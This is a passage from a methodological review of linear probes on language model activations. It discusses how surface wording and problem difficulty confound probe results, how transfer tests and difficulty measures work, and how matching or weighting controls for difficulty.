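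Filtering is harder when the cues are spread over ordinary wording. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) probed four models for the Bloom's taxonomy level of 1,128 questions. The taxonomy sorts educational tasks into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. There were 188 questions at each level. Wording is an obvious confound because recall questions often start with "define" or "list", and questions that ask for something new often start with "design".

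| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7 |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings | 62 |
| Classifier on weighted word counts | 73 |
| Linear probe | about 90 |

The probe's accuracy is 73 points above guessing, and word counts alone account for 56 of those points. Sentence embeddings, from a separate model that summarises a sentence as one vector, did worse than word counts, so the gap between the probe and the text classifier depends on which text classifier is used.

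Raimondi and Gabbrielli argue that the remaining 17 points reflect information beyond surface wording, because the probe mostly confused neighbouring levels while the text classifiers' mistakes were more scattered. But neighbouring levels are probably also similar in phrasing and difficulty. The probe also confused two distant levels, "apply" and "create", which the researchers attribute to both kinds of question being phrased as commands. In three of the models, accuracy reached 90% by layer 2 or layer 4, which suggests that combining nearby words into phrases may be enough to reach that accuracy.

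The data may contain other confounds. The questions came from two sources, computer science students' queries and a collection of multiple-choice questions. If the sources contributed different shares of each level, the probe could gain accuracy by detecting the source. Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that length was roughly balanced because a test for differences gave p = 0.053, but a result so close to the usual threshold is poor evidence of balance. The taxonomy also orders tasks by how demanding they are, so difficulty very likely rises with the level.

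When a text-only classifier scores nearly as high as a probe, surface features are enough to predict most of the labels in that dataset. The probe's score is then little evidence that the activations contain anything more. But the two may still use different information. Testing both on items where surface features and the label disagree would show whether they do.

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a word-based classifier ranked the problems in the benchmark's official test almost as well as a difficulty probe did. On 497 other problems, the classifier predicted difficulty much worse. On the official test alone, the probe would have seemed to offer no advantage. Surface features still explained about half of the variance in the probe's output.

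Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, wrote prompts with deliberately misleading words. Their probes predict three yes-or-no properties of a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in an external system. One misleading prompt says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the answer is in the prompt. The scores below count a prompt as correct only if all three predictions are right:

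| Method | Main test (%) | Misleading wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |
| Three text-only classifiers | 83.3–86.0 | 35.9–38.6 |

On the misleading prompts, the probes' lead over the best text-only classifier grew from 7–9 points to 20–24. The probes therefore use some information that the text-only classifiers miss. But they also lost 30–34 points, so the misleading words affected them too. Some of that loss may have another cause, because language models wrote and screened the prompts, which could be unusual in other ways.

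A probe's lead over text-only classifiers can also depend on the test set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes for unsafe prompts on XSTest, where safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" share alarming words with unsafe ones. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from other sources. They also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect whether a prompt sounds dangerous.

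### Testing on new datasets

A cue specific to one dataset should stop working on another, so researchers often test whether a probe transfers to new data without refitting. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 when the training and test items came from the same datasets. Only seven of the 29 datasets contained both labels, so in the other 22 the dataset alone determined the label.

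When a probe is transferred to a new dataset, its scores may all shift up or down even if it still ranks items well. In the same test, a nonlinear probe averaged 0.844 when each new dataset was scored separately but only 0.747 when the predictions were pooled. Accuracy is sensitive to such shifts because it depends on a fixed threshold. This may explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found on harmful prompts from new datasets, because each of those test sets had only one label and AUROC could not be computed.

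#### Style, specialty and source in medical questions

Two datasets usually differ in several ways at once, so when a probe fails to transfer between them, it is unclear which difference caused the failure. Mishra and colleagues varied three such differences separately. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each one, with a correct and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, a clinical note and casual internet language.

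Probes trained on the textbook style had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in that style. The averages fell as follows when one aspect of the data changed:

| Change | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.031 |
| New writing styles | 0.095 |
| MMLU medical questions | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

The facts were the same in every style, so the drop of 0.095 can be attributed to the rewriting. Training on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three styles other than textbook prose. On 84 questions that patients had posted online, the probes worked only for the two larger models, with AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.680, compared with 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller ones.

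On MedMCQA, the probes' AUROCs dropped to between 0.52 and 0.60. Mishra and colleagues tested whether question format caused the drop by rewriting 100 of these questions as MedQA-style patient cases without changing the answers. The AUROC was 0.561 before rewriting and 0.559 after. The combined effects of style and specialty were also too small to explain the drop. By elimination, the researchers attribute it to how MedMCQA's items are constructed, most likely to how the wrong answers were written.

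That conclusion is plausible but untested. Another possible cause is that MedMCQA is difficult for the models. If a model does not encode whether a MedMCQA answer is right, no probe can detect it from the activations. But a probe trained on MedMCQA also transferred poorly to MedQA, with an AUROC of 0.607, so the difficulty of MedMCQA's test items cannot be the whole explanation. Difficulty could still have made that probe's training data less informative.

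#### What a failed transfer means

A probe can fail to transfer to a new dataset even when that dataset's activations encode the property. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a correctness probe on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and tested it on HaluEval, which contains correct and made-up answers. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance, but a probe refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal (absolute cosine 0.08).

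The paper interprets this as a correctness signal that points in different directions in different datasets. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) similarly found that probes could decode correctness within each dataset but largely failed when trained on other tasks. But a high score after refitting could also come from surface cues in the new dataset, so the 0.99 on HaluEval needs the same controls as any other single-dataset score.

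Results can differ between models even when the datasets are the same. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), correctness probes for a Llama model were on average 18.9 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, and 15.2 points more accurate on datasets they were not trained on. On such datasets, the probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model were on average less accurate than this baseline.

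### Confounds that transfer with the probe

Successful transfer to another dataset is strong evidence that a probe does not rely on cues found in only one of the datasets, such as a template or unusual vocabulary, but it is no evidence against a confound that is related to the label in the same way in both.

Suppose a researcher tests the case-analysis probe on 400 new problems from another publisher. A probe that detects only difficulty will again be 75% accurate if hard problems are divided between the two groups as they were in the original set. Its accuracy would fall to 50% if half of each group were hard, and to 25% if the original proportions were reversed. The transfer test can therefore expose reliance on difficulty only if difficulty is related to the label differently in the new set. Matching the groups on difficulty creates this change deliberately.

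This matters for the most extensive transfer test of question-only probes for correctness. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on TriviaQA, using the difference of class means, and chose the layer on 10,000 questions kept apart from the main evaluation. For comparison, they trained classifiers on text embeddings of the same questions from a separate OpenAI model. The table shows the range of AUROCs across six models:

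| Test questions | Probe | Text-embedding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

The text-embedding classifier did better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but the probe did better for all six on questions about people, cities and arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifier had learned cues specific to TriviaQA, while the probe detected a transferable signal of the model's own competence. On GSM8K, neither method was much better than chance.

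The transfer makes cues specific to TriviaQA an unlikely explanation, but the probe could be detecting how familiar the subject of a question is. For one of the models, the correct answers with the highest probe scores on the birth-year questions concerned Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Most models and people would find questions about famous people or well-known cities easier than questions about obscure ones, and the same may be true of sums with small numbers. Familiarity would help little on GSM8K, which tests reasoning about everyday situations, so this explanation also fits the probe's failure there.

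The comparison with text embeddings shows that a classifier trained on those embeddings learned cues that transferred poorly. A text classifier built to estimate familiarity might still transfer as well as the probe, so the comparison does not show that the probe's signal is specific to the model.

The researchers also trained probes on each of the other datasets. The probes' directions were mostly at right angles to one another, and the main exception was the cities and notable people datasets. The researchers suggest that some of these probes had learned cues specific to their dataset. TriviaQA's variety probably made such cues less useful, which would explain why its probe transferred best.

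Difficulty raises the same problem in mathematics. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a nonlinear probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. The probe transferred well between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems. The paper infers that the probe captures general properties of the activations that predict correctness, rather than surface cues of one dataset. Difficulty could be such a property, because both datasets contain easier and harder problems, and a probe that ranked them by difficulty would predict success in each.

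The shared confound can also be the model's own judgement of an answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examined cases where the model's later judgement of an answer conflicted with whether it was correct, since the two usually agree. In these cases, probes trained on correctness labels often followed the model's judgement. Directions associated with that judgement transferred between maths problems and questions about films, but the direction associated with correctness was often reversed in the new domain.

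## How difficulty is defined and how strongly activations encode it

Testing on new data may not reveal that a probe relies on difficulty. This matters more when a linear probe can accurately recover difficulty from activations. In recent studies, correlations between probe scores and difficulty range from 0.10 to 0.88. The studies differ in who or what they measure difficulty for, and in whether they correct for simpler features such as topic.

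### Ways to measure difficulty

Some benchmarks come with difficulty ratings. MATH, for example, sorts competition problems into five levels. Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, trained a probe to separate level 1 from level 5 and used it to decide how many answers a model should generate for each problem. They left out the levels in between, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. According to *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), such ratings mainly reflect what is difficult for people, not for current models.

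Success rates don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they do depend on who took the test. If half the participants solve a problem in a contest for 13-year-olds and half solve another in a contest for top university applicants, the second problem is much harder. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates a problem's difficulty from the ability of the people who attempted it. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

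P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Suppose everyone in the easier contest has an ability of 0 and everyone in the harder one has an ability of 2. The two problems then have difficulties of 0 and 2, and a participant in the easier contest would solve the harder problem with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%. In practice, abilities vary within each contest, and software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together.

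Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, applied this method to 3,975 problems from American maths contests, using the published share of students who solved each one. Many of the problems are multiple choice, so the researchers added a probability c of guessing correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

With five options and c = 0.2, the 12% in the example becomes 30%. Ding and colleagues rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. A question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes has a difficulty of 0.134, and one about the integers in a 16 × 16 table has a difficulty of 0.784.

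The solvers can also be language models. For GSM8K, Ding and colleagues estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did the same for six benchmarks and compared the estimates with measures such as school grade, expert ratings and number of reasoning steps. The comparison used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings of the same items are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in GSM8K but at −0.08 in MATH.

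*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared real students' results on four exams with those of 21 models and found correlations from 0.13 for medical questions to 0.39 for SAT maths. Among the third of SAT maths problems that students found hardest, 32% were solved by at least 19 of the models. The low correlations are partly a ceiling effect. More than half of all the SAT maths problems were solved by at least 19 models, so the models' results barely distinguish those problems from one another.

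The probed model's success rate on a problem, meaning the share of its attempts that are correct, is the most direct measure of how difficult the problem is for that model, but the estimate is poor when it comes from only a few attempts. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, there is a 33% chance that five attempts will all succeed and a 26% chance that three or fewer will.

Researchers also estimate difficulty from the number of steps in a solution or the length of the model's reasoning, though neither measures failure rate directly. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* that reasoning length can mislead, because strong models often find the answer early and then keep exploring alternatives. They also found that some models write less on the hardest problems.

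The equation |x − 3| = 2x from the introduction shows how the measures can disagree. The case x ≥ 3 gives x = −3, which contradicts x ≥ 3, so the only solution is x = 1. Anyone who forgets this check will give two answers. The results below are invented:

| Measure | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Students' success | 35% solve it | Hard |
| Other models' success | 95% solve it | Easy |
| Probed model's own success | 3 of 10 attempts | Hard |
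| Steps in the solution | Two short cases and a check | Easy |
| Probed model's reasoning length | 200 tokens, well below its average | Easy |

The probed model skips the check on this problem, so its reasoning is short and it fails. In the example with 400 problems, a problem is hard if the probed model usually fails it, so this problem counts as hard. Measuring difficulty by other models' results or by reasoning length would classify it as easy.

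### Contest problems and grade-school problems

The largest study of difficulty probes is *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, in which Lugoloobi and Russell fitted probes across 60 model variants. They took random samples of 500 problems from Ding and colleagues' data and measured the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual difficulty by five-fold cross-validation. These were the best results for each type of problem:

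| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Maths contests | Students | 0.88 |
| Codeforces programming contests | Human contestants | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 |

The best probes for the Llama models with 70 billion parameters used layers 35 to 42 of 80, while the best contest maths probes for two large Qwen models used layers 61 and 74. Lugoloobi and Russell also compared the template tokens that follow the user's message, and the last token was usually the best. For programming problems, half of the best probes used the last token, and the rest used another of the last five. For maths problems, the best position was sometimes as far as 16 tokens from the end.

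Probes worked slightly better on larger models. The researchers fitted the formula 1 − ρ = C × N^−α, where ρ is the correlation and N is the number of parameters. For contest maths, α was 0.045, so making a model ten times larger would shrink the gap to a perfect correlation by only 10%.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans more strongly than difficulty for other models, but they compare the two on different problems. The problems used for human difficulty come from contests ranging from a middle-school competition to one of the hardest for American high-school students, so a probe can rank many of them correctly from the contest level alone. GSM8K, used for model difficulty, contains only grade-school word problems, so there is less variation in difficulty to predict.

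#### Steering and reinforcement learning

To test whether difficulty affects a model's behaviour, the researchers steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, by adding the probe's weight vector to its activations while it solved 500 MATH problems. Steering towards "easy" improved accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, and made the answers shorter, with more Python code. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached its length limit, while the steered model solved the problem. Steering towards "hard" mostly reduced accuracy.

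The improvement may have little to do with difficulty. The experiment compared different strengths of one direction in one model, and a direction that only discourages repetition could have produced the same result. In a pre-registered test in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, steering another model along a difficulty direction did not change its reasoning length.

Lugoloobi and Russell also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems, and they refitted the probes after each training step. The model's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probes for contest difficulty stayed the same or improved, while those for GSM8K difficulty lost up to half their performance in early and middle layers. Even after they removed the overall trend during training, the model was more accurate at steps where the contest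 probe did better (p < 0.001) and less accurate at steps where the GSM8K probe did better (p = 0.022).

They interpret this as reinforcement learning strengthening the encoding of human difficulty and overwriting the encoding of model-based difficulty, which is noisier. The evidence comes from one training run, whose successive steps are not independent, so the p-values are probably too small. The human and model-based labels also cover different problems.

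### Human and model difficulty on the same problems

The follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used the same contest problems for both kinds of difficulty. Besides the students' scores, it measured each model's own success rate, from 50 attempts per problem for two Qwen2.5-Math models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, a model with three levels of reasoning effort. The probes used activations from before the model began its answer. For comparison, the researchers also fitted regressions on weighted word counts and on question length. The table shows Spearman correlations on problems not used for fitting:

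| Target and method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Own success: probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success: word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
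| Own success: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Human difficulty was easier to predict than the model's own success even on the same problems, so the choice of dataset cannot fully explain the earlier gap. But this doesn't prove that the activations represent human difficulty more clearly, because the human scores are based on many students' results, while five attempts give only a noisy estimate of a model's success rate. Noisy labels lower the correlation for any method.

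#### The effect of more reasoning

As GPT-OSS reasoned more, the correlation for its own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The correlation for the word-count regression, which doesn't use activations, fell by almost as much, from 0.42 to 0.25. The researchers conclude that extended reasoning makes the success signal harder to read from the activations, but a simpler explanation is that success itself became harder to predict. With majority voting over five answers, the model solved 60% of the contest problems at low effort and 84% at high effort. More problems were therefore near a 100% success rate at high effort, and five attempts can hardly distinguish such problems.

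The study also used a probe to predict whether the majority answer would be correct on three other maths benchmarks. The probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, but most of this drop came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS failed just two of them at high effort, so the AUROC of 0.375 on that set is calculated from only 56 pairs of one solved and one failed problem. On the other two benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, the average fell only from 0.81 to 0.77.

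There is better evidence that human and model difficulty differ. The correlation between the success probe's predictions and human difficulty weakened from about 0.65 at low effort to 0.45 at high effort. At every effort level, the probe also predicted majority-vote success on the contest problems better than the students' difficulty scores did, so it must use information that human difficulty lacks. That information could still be about what is hard for most language models. A probe that predicts how often a model solves a problem also may not predict whether a particular attempt will succeed.

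GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, including ones it solved reliably, and this pattern became stronger with more reasoning effort. A researcher who used reasoning length to measure how hard problems are for this model would therefore partly be measuring how hard they are for students.

### Difficulty in 21 languages

In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested whether difficulty probes depend on English wording. They used GPT-5.1 to translate the contest problems into 20 other languages and fitted probes on the last prompt token of four models. They reserved the same 1,000 or so problems for testing in every language, so no probe was trained on a translation of a test problem.

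The average correlation was between 0.80 and 0.85 when the training and test languages were the same, and between 0.76 and 0.78 when they differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the correlation was highest at about layer 30 for a single language and about layer 16 for transfer between languages. Using the later layer for transfer lowered the correlation by 0.177, while using the middle layer for a single language lowered it by 0.014. Civelli and colleagues conclude that the model first forms a difficulty estimate shared by all languages and then makes it specific to each one.

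The transfer rules out English vocabulary as the main explanation. It doesn't establish the researchers' stronger claim that difficulty is a high-level internal signal rather than a by-product of surface features, because translation preserves a problem's topic, formulas, numbers and overall structure. If counting problems with large numbers are usually hard, a probe that detects them will work in Swahili as well as in English.

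### How much topic and wording explain

Several features that a model represents for other purposes, such as topic or the size of the numbers, may each be related to difficulty. A linear probe can combine them into a good difficulty score even if the model never estimates difficulty. When researchers write that a model "encodes" difficulty, their results usually show only that difficulty can be decoded from its activations.

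In the contest data, problem length correlates only weakly with difficulty for humans (0.15), but wording predicts it well. The probes reach correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, only 0.09 to 0.15 higher than a regression on counts of individual words. A text model that had learned more about mathematics might narrow that gap.

Lee and colleagues corrected for other features directly. They trained probes on DeepMath, a collection of hard maths problems with human difficulty ratings, and computed partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after accounting for other variables. Here the other variables were prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first answer token:

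| Model | Correlation with difficulty | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.846 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.820 | 0.291 |

All three partial correlations are positive, which the researchers emphasise, but the size of the drop is more informative. Qwen's correlation nearly disappears. The correction may be too strict, because a model's uncertainty could be part of how it represents difficulty. But this cannot explain the result for Llama, whose uncertainty correlated with difficulty at only 0.175. The most likely explanation there is topic. Some branches of mathematics are harder than others, so a probe that detects topic can predict difficulty, but it cannot rank problems by difficulty within a topic.

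The probes also reached correlations of 0.25 to 0.47 with the difficulty levels in MATH, without refitting. The average correlations within single subjects, such as algebra or geometry, were nearly the same, at 0.22 to 0.49, which suggests that the probes detect more than broad subject.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* measured difficulty by reasoning length, defined as the logarithm of the number of tokens that Qwen3.5-4B wrote on each of 497 olympiad problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Correlations with this measure were 0.77 to 0.79 for the probes, 0.60 for word counts and 0.52 for a set of 12 surface features. Surface features explained about half of the difficulty probe's output. The token limit blurs the differences among the hardest problems, since both of Qwen's attempts reached it on 141 of the problems.

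The same study trained probes on the activations of three other models, and these probes predicted Qwen's reasoning length about as well as the probe on Qwen's own activations. On held-out problems, the four probes' predictions correlated with one another at 0.926 or higher. The probes therefore seem to detect something about the problems that all four models represent, rather than Qwen's own estimate of how long it will think. A probe restricted to the direction in which the activations vary most reached a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.75 for a probe using 20 directions. The probe may do better with more directions because it combines many features, but a single difficulty signal spread across several of these directions could produce the same result.

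### How much score a property can borrow

Whatever difficulty probes detect, a probe for a related property can detect it too. Suppose a probe distinguishes hard problems from easy ones with an AUROC of A, and its score carries no other information about the property. If a share p₁ of the problems with the property are hard and a share p₀ of the others are, its AUROC for the property is

0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)(A − 0.5).

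In the case-analysis example, p₁ is 0.75 and p₀ is 0.25, so the probe's margin over chance is halved. If the probe detects difficulty perfectly, this gives the 0.75 calculated earlier.

The correlations from the contest data give more realistic values. If probe scores and difficulty are jointly normal, a Spearman correlation of 0.87 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93 for telling the harder half of the problems from the easier half, and a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to about 0.69. With the same 75% and 25% split, a case-analysis probe could reach an AUROC of 0.71 by detecting human difficulty, but only about 0.60 by detecting GPT-OSS's own success at high effort. Both figures would probably be lower for a set of problems with a narrower range of difficulty.

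Human difficulty can therefore be the more serious confound even when the researcher cares only about the model. If the probed model solved all 400 problems, its success rate would not vary between problems, so it could not be a confound. But the activations would still carry information about which problems students find hard, and the probe could use it.

The right measure of difficulty to control for depends on the property:

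| Property | Measure to control for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of reasoning, such as case analysis | Human difficulty and the model's own success | Both are decodable, and either may differ between the groups |
| Whether the model will succeed | Human difficulty and other models' success | The model's own success is the target |
| Whether the model saw the problem in training | Human difficulty or the success of models that never saw it | Memorisation raises the model's own success |
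| Whether the prompt is a test | Ratings of how demanding each request is | Many everyday requests have no correct answer, so success rates don't exist |

A probe for proof depth is meant to detect the number of steps in a proof, so controlling for the number of steps would remove the signal it is looking for. Controlling for failure rates also removes part of that signal, because deeper proofs are harder. If the probe still works after controlling for failure rates, that is some evidence that it detects depth, but a probe that stops working may also have been detecting depth.

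## Comparing tasks matched on difficulty

A researcher can stop a probe from using difficulty by comparing the problems that have the property with a matched control, a set of problems without the property that has the same distribution of difficulty. Difficulty then no longer predicts the label. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that most studies that predict a model's success from its internal states do not control for problem difficulty, and that the rest do so only partially.

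### Matching and weighting

Exact matching keeps equal numbers of both kinds of problem at each level of difficulty. In the case-analysis example, the two smaller cells of the table hold 50 problems each. The researcher keeps all of those and draws 50 at random from each of the larger cells:

| | Hard | Easy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs case analysis | 50 of 150 | 50 of 50 | 100 |
| Does not need it | 50 of 50 | 50 of 150 | 100 |

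A classifier that labels every hard problem "case analysis" is now right about 50 hard problems and 50 easy ones out of 200, so its accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. Matching discards half the data, and the result depends partly on which problems are drawn, so it makes sense to repeat the draw several times and average the scores.

Both the training and the test problems should be matched on difficulty. If the test set is unmatched, relying on difficulty still raises a probe's score. If only the test set is matched, the probe learns to use difficulty in training, which only adds noise to its test predictions. Cross-validation folds need balancing too. If the training folds contain slightly too many hard case-analysis problems, the test fold contains slightly too few, and a probe that has learned to use difficulty will score below chance. Dividing each of the four cells evenly among the folds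 prevents this.

Exact matching can change which method looks best. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) used probes on sentence embeddings to predict how many propositions a sentence contains. Token count correlated with the correct count at 0.810, higher than two of the three probes. But on pairs of sentences with exactly the same length, a rule-based proposition counter fell to 0.416, below chance (0.5), while the probes still worked.

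Few problems have exactly the same failure rate, so matching on difficulty usually requires grouping problems into bins. Braun does this for length, sorting prompts into ten bins by number of tokens and keeping equal numbers from both sets in each bin. Items in the same bin can still differ, which is also a limitation of shuffling labels within bins. Another option is to pair each case-analysis problem with the most similar problem of the other kind and drop pairs whose failure rates differ by more than, for example, five percentage points.

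Weighting keeps every problem. Each one gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of its own label at its level of difficulty. Three quarters of the hard problems need case analysis, so these get a weight of 4/3 and the other hard problems get 4. For easy problems, the weights are the other way round. Every cell then has a total weight of 200. The usual formula for effective sample size gives

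(Σw)² / Σw² = 800² / 2,133 = 300,

so the weighted data are worth about 300 equally weighted problems, compared with 200 after matching. But if only 1% of hard problems did not need case analysis, each of these would get a weight of 100, and a handful of problems would determine the result.

An item's propensity score is the probability that it has the property, given its confounds. A logistic regression can estimate this score from several confounds at once. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) did this for linguistic features of questions put to language models. It plotted the scores of questions with and without each feature to show where the two groups were comparable.

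### Pairs that differ in one edit

Two problems that differ by a single edit are matched on everything the edit doesn't change, including unmeasured variables. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. They paired each of 600 valid conclusions with an invalid one that differed by one change of meaning. A probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it was not trained on, compared with 0.759 for a baseline that used only word overlap.

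Most of the edits reversed a statement, which can leave a cue such as an added "not". A larger set of counterparts included 73 that reordered essentially the same words as the valid conclusion, and the AUROC on these was 0.897. In a second task, an ant moved around a grid and the model had to judge whether a statement of the ant's final position was true. Each false position was the true end of another path, so a classifier that saw only the stated position scored exactly 0.500. The probe scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on paths too long for the model to follow.

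For case analysis, one could pair "Solve |x − 3| = 2x for real x" with "Solve |x − 3| = 2x for x < 3". The answer to both is x = 1, and the wording is almost the same, but the second problem has only one case to consider. It is also easier, because forgetting about x ≥ 3 cannot cause a mistake. Larger numbers would make the second problem harder, but the two problems would then differ in the size of their numbers as well as in how many cases they have.

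### GSM1k as a twin of GSM8K

Researchers can also commission a new set of problems matched to an existing one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write new problems in the style of GSM8K to test whether models had memorised the original benchmark. The writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed two checks, an independent solution and a quality audit. Zhang and colleagues then discarded some of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models tend to do worse with larger numbers. The remaining 1,205 problems form GSM1k.

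They checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, where guessing gives 20%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the excess could be chance.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k, with standard deviations of about 1. With so few people, the test could have missed a real difference of half a problem.
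- Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets. Neither could have memorised GSM8K, but such early models solve few of these problems, so they could hardly have revealed a difference in difficulty.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two sets are very similar but not identically distributed. A probe might detect differences that people miss, because it can combine small cues from hundreds of problems. Braun therefore recommends also testing such sets with a text-only classifier.

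### Errors in the difficulty labels

Matching balances the recorded difficulty, which may differ from the true difficulty. Suppose the recorded tier is wrong for 20% of the problems in every cell of the case-analysis table. The problems recorded as hard are then

- with case analysis: 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 50 = 120 + 10 = 130, of which 120 (92.3%) are truly hard;
- without case analysis: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 150 = 40 + 30 = 70, of which 40 (57.1%) are truly hard.

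A probe that detects true difficulty perfectly, and nothing else, therefore has an AUROC within this tier of

0.5 + (0.923 − 0.571) / 2 = 0.676.

Among the problems recorded as easy, 30 of the 70 with case analysis and 10 of the 130 without it are truly hard, which gives the same result. Matching has lowered the AUROC of true difficulty only from 0.75 to about 0.68. With errors in 10% of the labels, it would fall to 0.61, and with errors in 5%, to 0.56. The errors also make the two groups look more alike in difficulty than they are, so the researcher can keep 280 problems instead of 200 and may think the match is better than it is.

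Errors of this size are realistic when difficulty is estimated from a few attempts per problem. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) called a MATH problem difficult if a small Qwen model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They measured the agreement between the lists of difficult problems from two evaluations of the same model by dividing the number of problems on both lists by the number on at least one. The expected agreement was 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. If the lists are equally long, about 23% of the problems on one are missing from the other with 8 attempts, and about 16% with 16. An agreement of 0.80 required about 40 attempts, and 0.90 a projected 242. These numbers depend on how many problems are close to the 10% threshold.

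Pooling attempts is better than combining several rough labels. With 128 attempts per problem, Chakma and colleagues found agreement of 0.88 when they calculated a single success rate, and 0.79 when they split the attempts into four blocks and required a problem to count as difficult in every block.

### Checking the match

A balance table lists the average of each possible confound in both groups and the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. Before matching, 75% of the case-analysis problems and 25% of the others are hard, a difference of 1.15 standard deviations, and after matching the difference is zero. The table should also include variables that were not used for matching, such as prompt length, topic and source, because matching on difficulty can make these less balanced. A significance test is a poor substitute, since discarding data raises the p-value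 even if the groups are no more alike.

New attempts at the matched problems can reveal errors in the original labels. In the example with 20% errors, half of the problems in each group were originally labeled hard. If the problems were relabeled with the same error rate, 61% of the case-analysis problems would be labeled hard, but only 39% of the others.

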